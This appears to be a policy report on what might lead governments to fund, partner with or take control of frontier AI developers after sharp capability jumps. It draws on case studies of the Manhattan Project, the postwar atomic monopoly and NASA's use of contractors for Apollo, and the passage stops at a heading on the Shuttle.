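# Government partnerships with frontier AI developers after sharp capability jumps, and what would trigger them

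## What a capability jump is and how a state can get involved

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American and get most of their money from private investors and customers. Governments already test some models and buy them for ministries and armies, and a few states put public money behind their own national companies. Governments have gone further with other technologies. The most often cited examples are the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, where the state paid for the work and set its goal. If AI abilities rise sharply, will governments join or fund the projects that produce them, and what would make them do so?

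### How to tell that a jump has happened

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly faster than the preceding trend, or one that opens a new dangerous or strategic ability. Showing a break from trend requires a measure that stays comparable for years. Most AI tests don't, because models soon score close to the maximum. Pretraining loss has lasted better. It measures how badly a model, after the first stage of its training, predicts the next piece of text in passages it has never seen, so lower is better.

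Text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, the loss over N tokens is −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and a 2026 model had a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the right next token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

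Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, then examined how steady the fall had been. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

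The factor of seven is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, author of the newsletter thezvi, reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the newer method makes longer tokens, each one is harder to guess, and the early part of the curve looks flatter than it should. Correcting for this would shrink the factor of seven but would not affect the steep stretch of 2026, which came long after the change.

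The cause is also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing the jump mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, although AI made real design contributions to the latest models. The cause doesn't change what the models can do now, but it matters a good deal to a government because a company that has caught up on a backlog will slow down again, while one whose models speed up the making of the next models may not.

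A larger problem is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. An official who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. So a sharp fall in loss is decent evidence of a jump, but a flat loss is hardly evidence that there hasn't been one.

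The other half of the definition, a new dangerous or strategic ability, is even harder to predict. According to OpenAI, powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once loss fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Nobody had known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while a model's abilities change abruptly, and a security ministry probably cares about the change in abilities.

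Under the working definition in Anthropic's safety policy, a capability jump occurs when overall progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible reason. The company wrote in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's separate investigation of Anthropic that the company had already crossed it.

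### Why a government may learn late

Developers use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical column on techtrenches.dev, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that his company held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from February to June 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identifies three more unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, in charts that Kaplan published in December. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic had released.

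The gap between public and internal models affects the measured rate of improvement as well as the level of capability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that capability jumped once at Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models rules that out. Anyone outside the company, including officials, would have been working from public data that supports the wrong conclusion.

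A state could instead watch computing power, since large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year needed less than 10²⁶ operations for a single training run, in many cases far less, according to 机器之心. These included models that advanced the frontier, which a reporting threshold at that level would have missed.

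That leaves what the companies themselves disclose. Anthropic kept parts of METR's findings out of the public report. When it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run, nobody outside could check the old date or the new one, as a techtrenches.dev column complains. The column concedes that the prospectus is worth more than a blog post, because a false statement there carries legal risk. But securities law can also delay disclosure. Mowshowitz thought it might stop Anthropic from publishing its loss curve until its post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December, but Kaplan chose to publish it on 4 December. A government that depends on such choices learns about a jump when a company decides to tell it.

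### Six forms of involvement

Once a government knows about a capability jump, it has more options than leaving a company alone or seizing it. The table lists six, roughly from least to most state involvement.

| Form | What the state gives | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Testing access | Expert testers, secret knowledge about threats | Early knowledge of what a model can do |
| Purchase | Money, and the standing of a large customer | Use of the model on the contract's terms |
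| Joint funding | Part of the cost, in cash, land, power, data or computing | A share in the results and some say over the goals |
| Part ownership | Capital, or relief from a debt | A share of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Direction of the company's decisions | Often only an order; sometimes legal protection or compensation | The last word on what the company trains, releases or sells |
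| State-run project | The budget, the sites and the blame if it fails | The results, and control over who knows of them |

The order is only rough, because the amount of money a government puts into a company doesn't determine how much control it takes. In 2009 the US Treasury put about $50 billion into the bankrupt carmaker General Motors and ended up with some 61% of the shares. The Obama administration had pushed out the chief executive first, but it then left the running of the company to its managers. In October 2022 the US government barred American firms from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, so it decided who could be a customer, although it paid the chipmakers nothing. Some governments hold a "golden share", which can cost next to nothing and lets them veto a few named decisions, such as a sale to foreigners.

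In AI too, a contract worth billions may give a state no say over what a developer trains next, while a short government order can decide it. People who judge a state's involvement by how much it spends will mistake some large purchases for takeovers and miss some real takeovers.

### Takeover or many small levers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early argument for expecting the deepest forms of state involvement in the table. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world, considers how governments would respond to a project close to a takeoff. A takeoff is a rapid climb from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. Given the security stakes, Bostrom expected a state to try to nationalize, or take ownership of, such a project on its own territory. He thought powerful states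 might also steal foreign projects or destroy those they could not get.

The argument depends on the state recognizing the takeoff. In 2014, Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for one, and he worried that small projects would go unnoticed. The large developers of 2026 are hard to overlook as companies, but their best models still stay out of sight for months, so a state could still miss a takeoff.

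By 2024, talk of a new Manhattan Project was common, partly because of a widely read forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that year that the comparison was misleading. They expected "soft nationalization", in which the state gains increasing control over private developers through rules, contracts and access rights, without a change of owner. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, ranging from mild ones, such as reporting duties and government liaison officers inside the companies, to stronger ones, such as security clearances for researchers, permits for large training runs and seats on the board. They expected officials to use whichever levers seemed necessary to address current security concerns, and to take full ownership last, if at all.

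They opposed nationalization for three reasons. It would remove the competition that, in their view, gave the United States its lead. It would be extremely difficult, both legally and practically, because the AI laboratories of Google, Microsoft and Meta were closely integrated into businesses worth more than a trillion dollars each. It would also be unnecessary, because cheaper tools could secure most of what the government wanted.

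The second reason still fits Google but fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well. AI is their whole business, so a state could in principle take over either one without breaking up a search engine or an office-software business. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 adds a new obstacle, because public shareholders would want the market price for their shares.

A deeper objection is that these reasons treat AI as an ordinary industry. If a president came to believe that one company was weeks away from something that would decide the balance of power, government lawyers would probably find a legal way to act, as lawyers did in past wars. Cheng and Katzke partly accept this. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up develops an AI method for designing viruses that would let more than a hundred laboratories make targeted pathogens. The government buys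 the company outright and bans the research elsewhere. Because the firm in that scenario is small and the danger is specific, the state has a clear target. Cheng and Katzke largely agree with Bostrom about what a frightened state would do in that situation, but they disagree about how often it will arise.

Cheng and Katzke seem closer to right about a rise like the one in OpenAI's data. Outsiders could plot that rise only in November, some nine months after the slope changed, and people still dispute its cause, so it would be hard to nationalize a company over it. Bostrom's prediction seems more plausible if a sudden new ability frightens people.

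### Triggers, enabling conditions and signs

Arguments about what will make governments act often confuse triggers, enabling conditions and signs. A trigger is an event or finding that causes a government to move to a deeper form of involvement. An enabling condition makes the move possible without causing it, such as an existing law, spare money in a budget, or officials who understand the technology. A sign is something outsiders can observe that suggests a joint project is under way but doesn't cause it. If a test shows that a model can hack into power stations, and ministers respond by placing officers in the company, the test result is the trigger and the law that lets them do it is an enabling condition. Job advertisements for AI researchers with top-secret clearance would be a sign.

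An event is usually considered a trigger if, without it, the government would not have acted at about the same time and to the same extent. Applying this test to AI requires care because new abilities now arrive almost monthly, so every government decision closely follows some alarming result. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a result triggered a decision. Stronger evidence is that officials acted on a result after ignoring similar ones, or that they named it in their own documents.

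Signs need a different test: how much more likely each one is if a joint project exists than if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a hidden project at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A sign that is ten times as likely with a project as without one raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about one chance in three. A large defence contract barely changes the odds, because a government might sign one either way.

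## The atomic bomb project and the government monopoly that followed

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, is the usual model for a state-run effort to develop a dangerous technology. The government set the goal, funded the work and owned the plants, and Congress then kept atomic energy under a government monopoly until 1954. Historians have had the records for decades and can check which events led officials to act and which did not.

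### Two years of small sums

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons made uranium nuclei break into two roughly equal pieces. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Nazi Germany for Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result and calculated how much energy the splitting released. Frisch called it fission. Each fission releases a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and physicists soon saw that this chain reaction might run a power station or, if it was fast enough, set off a bomb.

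The American government heard about the discovery of fission within weeks. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the War Department's official account, released in August 1945, the Columbia physicist George Pegram telephoned the Navy in March 1939 and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to meet its representatives. The Navy asked the physicists to keep it informed, but nothing came of this first contact.

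After that, refugees from Europe did most of the lobbying. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. Einstein thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by boat. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, did not get to see him until 11 October. According to Gosling's official short history, *The Manhattan Project* (1999), Roosevelt at first worried about where to find the money but came round over breakfast the next morning.

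President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen research projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already had a budget of several million dollars. Gosling writes that private foundations paid for most of the university work on fission in 1939 and 1940.

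By April 1940 the committee also knew that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had switched to uranium research, but officials had no reason to think that anyone could finish a bomb before the war ended. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who from June 1940 ran the government's new agency for military research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The physicist Arthur Compton led it, and his group reported in May 1941. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* listed radioactive material to scatter over an enemy as the first military use and a bomb as the last, and it ruled out having one before 1945. A second review in July could not promise any immediate application.

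### The estimate that changed minds

The better case came from Britain. Frisch had moved to Birmingham, where he and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) first explains why earlier ideas for a bomb would fail. Those ideas relied on slowing the neutrons down, since slow neutrons split uranium more readily. But a slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to find its next nucleus, and by then the hot uranium has expanded enough to let the neutrons escape. The explosion would be no bigger than one from ordinary explosives. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain the chain reaction, and their number would multiply by about 2.7 every four billionths of a second.

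Frisch and Peierls then estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Fission produces neutrons throughout a lump of the metal, but they escape only through its surface, so there is a critical radius at which production and loss balance. Frisch and Peierls put this radius at 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The mean free path is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the fission cross-section, the effective target area of each nucleus. They took σ to be 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gave a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres, a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres and a critical mass of 600 grams. They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram.

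The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Nobody had measured the cross-section σ for fast neutrons, and Frisch and Peierls guessed too high. The critical radius varies as 1/σ and the mass as the cube of the radius, so a guess of twice the true σ gives one-eighth of the true mass. Reed reviewed the physics in detail in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) and still judges the analysis fundamentally sound.

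The small amount mattered because it meant that one large plant could supply the uranium and a bomber could carry the weapon, whereas Einstein had described a bomb carried by ship. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 100,000 separating tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. If each bomb needed 46 kilograms, the same plant would have taken about fifteen months to supply one, which is far less alarming but still feasible in a long war.

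The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on the science of air warfare, and he had a new committee, code-named MAUD, formed to investigate it. Frisch and Peierls advised the committee but could not sit on it because they were refugees. By July 1941 the committee had raised the estimated critical mass to ten kilograms and concluded that a bomb could fit on existing aircraft and be ready in about two years. Bush received a draft of its report that month, days after the second discouraging American review.

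The British date was wrong by two years. Compton's group had made a better forecast, "not before 1945", but its report had prompted no action. The MAUD report gave Bush a quantity of material, a method of separating it and a date that fell within the war, and he did not wait for the third American review. On 9 October 1941 he presented the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to go as fast as he could on research and development, to explore construction with the Army, and to come back before starting production. Compton's committee, which had not seen the British report, reached much the same view on 6 November. It estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a wide range that included the true value, and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million.

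The MAUD report meets the test for a trigger. Fear of Germany alone can't have been enough, because officials had felt it since 1939 and had committed only $300,000 in response. The British estimate was the change by October 1941, and Bush relied on it in his account to the president. A competing explanation is that American opinion was turning anyway, since Compton and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence were lobbying hard and new measurements looked promising. That probably would have brought a decision within months. But the October meeting came before Compton's committee had reported and two months before Pearl Harbor, so neither the committee's report nor the attack can explain it.

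Bush also had an agency with its own money and direct access to the president, which the scientists of 1939 had lacked. The old Uranium Committee had depended on the Army and Navy for funds. The new agency enabled Bush to act on the British report, which might otherwise have sat unaddressed through the winter.

### War money and Army control

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Germany declared war four days later. The best single date for the commitment is 19 January 1942, 34 months after the call to the Navy, when Roosevelt returned Bush's report on Compton's findings with a handwritten "OK". The Department of Energy (2010), in a later edition of the official short history, says that no single decision created the project, but dates the essential pieces to that note.

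| Date | Step | Money |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | First purchase of materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | First research contract, with Columbia University | $40,000 |
| November 1941 | All sixteen projects approved so far | about $300,000 |
| December 1941 | One grant, for Lawrence's work on separating uranium | $400,000 |
| Mid-1942 | Proposed budget for 1943, for the Army and the scientists together | about $84 million |
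| December 1942 | Full-scale plants | $500 million |

Most of the growth came after the United States entered the war, and it is hard to imagine a peacetime president secretly spending half a billion dollars on a process that had not yet worked. The British estimate persuaded the government to investigate whether a bomb could be built, but it took the war for the government to commit to building one.

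In May 1942 Bush's scientists could not choose between four ways of making bomb material, so they recommended pursuing all four. This required building factories, and that summer the Army's Corps of Engineers took charge because it knew construction and could keep secrets. The project's first commander was cautious and put off buying the main site, in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army replaced him with Leslie Groves, who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had secured the site and a higher priority for scarce materials. By then the effort had moved from joint funding of university research to a state-run project, the deepest of the six forms of involvement.

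The fear of a German bomb, which drove the American project, turned out to be mistaken. An Allied intelligence mission established only late in the war that the German programme had never got beyond the laboratory and had stalled by mid-1942, about when the American programme began to expand rapidly.

### How the state brought in companies

Groves had money, land and authority but no staff who could build an entirely new kind of chemical plant. He wanted DuPont, the chemical and explosives company, to make plutonium, a second bomb material, in nuclear reactors. DuPont didn't want the job. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the research, and on 10 November 1942 its managers told Groves that on the most favourable assumptions they might manage regular production in 1945, but that the odds were poor. Groves was encouraged that they hadn't refused. He sent DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December,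 the day before Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Nobody could have put a fixed price on such a plant, so the two sides signed a cost-plus contract, under which the government paid all of DuPont's costs and a set fee of one dollar. Because the fee did not grow with the costs, DuPont had nothing to gain by padding them, though it also had little to gain by saving. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, its leaders refused any profit and any part in atomic weapons after the Second World War. The government received the patents from the work and in return indemnified the company against any losses or liabilities. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943) preserves the agreement's wording, under which the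 contractor "will attempt" to design, build and run the plant, leaving the government with the risk of failure.

DuPont did insist on complete control of the plutonium work. The Chicago physicists who had invented the process became advisers to the company's engineers, and resented it at first. So the state owned the project and set its goal and deadline, while a private firm made most of the daily decisions. This arrangement, known as government-owned, contractor-operated, spread across the project. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Stone & Webster built the plant that separated uranium with magnets, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical manufacturer, ran it. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, handling salaries and purchases while the Army guarded the site. All but one of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories still work this way.

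Groves could not make a contractor stay. In September 1945 DuPont asked him to find a replacement, and in 1946 it left Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, although the secretary of war had pleaded with the company's president. General Electric took over. DuPont came back in 1950 to build the Savannah River plant, which made material for hydrogen bombs, but only with a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it. The fee was again a dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont had only just received its wartime dollar because closing that contract had taken so long. According to the American Institute of Physics, DuPont collected its costs and a dollar a year under the Savannah River contract until 1989.

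### Secrecy and cost

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. In 1939 Szilard's group asked physicists to hold back papers on fission, but the effort failed because Frédéric Joliot in France refused. In 1940 American journals began sending papers that might be unsafe to publish to a committee of physicists. The scheme was entirely voluntary, but it worked well enough that a Soviet physicist noticed the absence of fission papers. Once the Army was in charge, secrecy covered inventions as well. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, counts 5,600 inventions recorded by the project by the end of 1946, and 1,250 secret patent applications filed for them.

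Secrecy also freed Groves from politics. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. Soviet intelligence knew much more, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents had been sending it reports since the summer of 1942.

The project cost about $2.2 billion in total, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, roughly fifteen times the first estimate of about $148 million. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts spending in the peak year at 1% of the federal budget and 0.4% of national economic output. Its table gives that year as 1946, which must be a mistake. The monthly figures in Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, which a reader copied out under one of Wellerstein's articles, show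 $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946, and the percentages fit 1944.

About 80% of this money paid for the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% went to Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed. The estimate of how much material a bomb needed also rose. It doubled in late 1942, and in July 1943 the director of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, warned that he needed three times as much as previously thought. Groves enlarged the plants in response. The government had joined the project on the basis of an optimistic estimate, and nobody proposed stopping once more accurate ones were available.

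Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that the project's workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, about 0.2% of the American labour force. Turnover was so high (20% a month among construction workers at Hanford) that the project made around 610,000 hires in all. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives a figure of well over 600,000 people, which probably counts some workers twice. The power records that Reed found imply that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the nation's electricity, far below the popular figure of one-seventh given in official histories.

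### The monopoly and its opening

After the war, politicians and scientists argued over which part of the government should control the bomb, and no one influential proposed handing it to private industry. The first bill, which Truman initially backed, gave the military a strong role and set a penalty of ten years in prison for scientists who breached secrecy. Many of the project's own scientists campaigned against it. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

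Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material and the plants that made it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissile material. Information about weapons, fissile material and atomic power was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government, until the commission decided otherwise. A company could work on atomic energy only as a government contractor.

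The government monopoly suited bomb-making but was a poor fit for generating electricity. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to invest in them in the United States. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 so that the Atomic Energy Commission could license companies to own and run reactors. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

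Utilities then faced the liability problem that DuPont had solved by contract. Insurers would cover each reactor for only about $60 million, and a 1957 government study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. No utility's board would accept that risk. The Price-Anderson Act, passed the same year, required operators to buy all the private insurance they could get, had the government cover the next $500 million, and capped everyone's liability at the sum of the two, $560 million. Victims would depend on Congress for any compensation above that. Critics have long called the cap a subsidy that makes operators less careful because they don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Supporters reply that the industry would not have existed without it, and that a bankrupt utility couldn't pay victims anyway. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently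 in 2024.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually have the 1942 version in mind, but it is a poor model for AI companies because their finances and customers are different. The Congressional Research Service noted, in a comparison with energy research, that the government was the only customer for the bomb, and the same contrast applies to AI. Plutonium had no market, so DuPont gave up nothing by working for a one-dollar fee, and its large chemical business supported it in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling their models. A contract that paid their costs and took their output would end their business, and their investors would want far more compensation than DuPont's ever had reason to ask for.

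Government money would also matter less today. The bomb project's peak-year share of the American economy, 0.4%, would now come to about $120 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested well over twice that in 2025, much of it in data centres. In 1942 only the government could pay for the plants, whereas companies are now building the AI equivalent on their own initiative.

The most important difference from AI may be staffing. Groves took physicists from universities and engineers from firms that had never worked on fission, so no one was ahead of him. The people who know how to train the strongest AI models already work for a handful of companies, and a government that took over one would still have to persuade its staff to stay. After the war, Groves could not persuade DuPont to stay, even though he offered to pay all its costs.

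The comparison is stronger where the government would again be the only buyer, as with a model trained on classified weapons data. The natural arrangement there would be a contractor-run laboratory with cost-plus terms and an indemnity.

Officials got the atomic bomb project going when they had an estimate that gave a quantity, a method and a date, and feared that a rival might get there first. Neither the estimate nor the fear had to be accurate. In AI, China is the feared rival, but an estimate like MAUD's is harder to write. OpenAI can predict that its models' loss will keep falling, but not which abilities will come with it. A government told on that basis to expect something important might well do what the Navy did in 1939 and ask to be kept informed.

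The settlement of 1954 to 1957 is probably a closer parallel for today's AI companies than the wartime project. It dealt with private owners selling a useful product that carried a small risk of catastrophe, and it gave them limited liability along with a licence that the commission could refuse. But the state already owned the technology and could set terms for letting companies in. AI developers are already in business, so a government that wanted to license them would have to pass legislation or offer something in exchange. A cap on liability is one of the few things it could offer that they can't buy elsewhere.

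## How NASA used companies, from Apollo to commercial cargo

The 1954 law let private companies own reactors, but the government kept control of spaceflight for another half-century. After Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958, the agency hired companies to build rockets and spacecraft that it then owned and flew, including those used for the Moon landings. In 2006 it began paying companies to develop craft that they would own, with NASA as a customer. The first large test of this approach was delivering cargo to the International Space Station.

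### Sputnik and Gagarin

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a metal ball weighing 84 kilograms, and radio amateurs around the world could hear it beep. American officials worried more about the rocket, because Soviet engineers had built it to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

Congress opened hearings the next month. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pursue speculative military research, and in July President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, which opened in October. NASA spent about $146 million in its first financial year and $744 million in 1961. The warnings about fission had led to only $6,000 in funding in their first eleven months.

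In 1939, physicists were asking a few officials to believe that an atomic bomb, which nobody had built, would work. Few people outside physics knew enough to demand one. Sputnik was already in orbit, and anyone with a radio could check, so newspapers and voters could press Congress for a response. Eisenhower's National Security Council had privately predicted in May 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain great prestige. The administration responded with Vanguard, a small scientific project that it barred from interfering with military missiles. The council was right, but the government committed large sums to space only after Sputnik.

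Publicity was one difference, but the government also had more to build on in 1957 than in 1939, when there was no uranium industry to fund. The Army already had a rocket team under Wernher von Braun, who had built the V-2 missile for Germany, and the team launched an American satellite within four months of Sputnik.

Even so, Sputnik did not immediately lead to a commitment to land on the Moon. NASA began studying a crewed landing in 1959, but Eisenhower refused to fund one when his advisers put the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. His successor, John F. Kennedy, was also reluctant at first. In March 1961 he gave NASA extra money for large rockets but put off a decision on the spacecraft, called Apollo. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy soon asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon, a question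 quoted in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. NASA could quickly answer yes because of its earlier studies. On 25 May, six weeks after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. He wanted an extra $531 million in the first year and expected to need another $7 billion to $9 billion over five years.

Gagarin's flight is a good candidate for the trigger, because Kennedy had declined to fund the same spacecraft three weeks earlier. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the spending made sense only as part of a race with the Soviet Union, since he was not that interested in space. But the CIA-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs failed in the same week as his inquiry. Kennedy needed a success of some kind, and nobody can fully separate the effects of the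 two embarrassments. Sputnik mattered because it had led to the creation of NASA, which could take the job.

### A state project built by contractors

For decades nobody could say exactly what Apollo cost. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Casey Dreier, an analyst at the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, describes notes from a NASA meeting on the question that record discrepancies of 15% to 20%. NASA's official total was $25.4 billion, but it did not include separate costs for the main spacecraft, the lander or the Saturn V rocket (Dreier, 2020, *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo*). Dreier used the original budget documents to calculate a total of $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. By most accounts, Webb had roughly doubled his engineers' estimate before giving the White House a figure of about $20 billion,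 which is probably why Apollo's overrun looks so modest beside the Manhattan Project's.

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, and Apollo accounted for about half of NASA's share that year. In its peak year, Apollo cost about 0.4% of national output, the same as the atomic bomb project in its peak year.

Contractors received between 80% and 90% of NASA's budget and employed most of the workforce, which *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (Fox Business, 2019) puts at 400,000 people. NASA's own staff peaked at about 36,000.

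NASA nevertheless decided what the companies would build. In 1962 it chose to send two craft to lunar orbit on one rocket and to send only a small lander to the surface. North American Aviation, which had already won the contract for the main spacecraft, had to adapt its design. Grumman, an aircraft maker, then won the contract for the lander. At NASA's centre in Huntsville, Alabama, von Braun's engineers designed the first stage of the Saturn V and built the earliest examples themselves before Boeing took over production. That experience put them in a good position to judge contractors' explanations for problems.

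The contracts supported this control. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of its later cargo programme, describes two powers the agency held over contractors from its early days. "Insight" was the ability to look inside a company's design, testing and operations, and "oversight" was the power to supervise them. As in the atomic project, the government generally paid the contractors' costs plus a fee, so it also paid for delays and mistakes.

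NASA's control over its contractors had limits. In late 1965 a NASA review led by Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who ran Apollo, severely criticized North American's management. In January 1967 a fire in the company's spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA ordered a long list of changes and pressured North American into replacing the executive in charge. But NASA kept the company, because starting again with another would have made it miss its deadline for landing on the Moon.

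Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Some of the fall after that was normal, because designing and testing a spacecraft costs more than flying it. The rest happened because the United States was winning the race to the Moon. NASA ended Saturn V production in 1968, when the country was pulling ahead, and cancelled three planned landings in 1970. The Cato Institute counts ten planned missions to the lunar surface, of which seven flew and six landed. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA explained that Apollo's objectives "have been accomplished" and requested no more money for the program. By 1975 the agency's share of federal spending was back to about 1%.

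People still disagree about what to learn from this. The New Atlantis' *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (2016) is a polemic against space officials who keep trying to repeat Apollo with Mars as the target, after hundreds of billions of dollars of later spending achieved little. The Planetary Society's explanation is that Apollo, unlike most later programmes, had the money it needed when it needed it. Its *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts the cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion for Apollo and a projected $105 billion for Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, both in 2025 dollars. Both sides can be right, because the method worked with the money Kennedy was willing to spend, and no later president has felt the same need to spend that much.

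### The Shuttle's retirement

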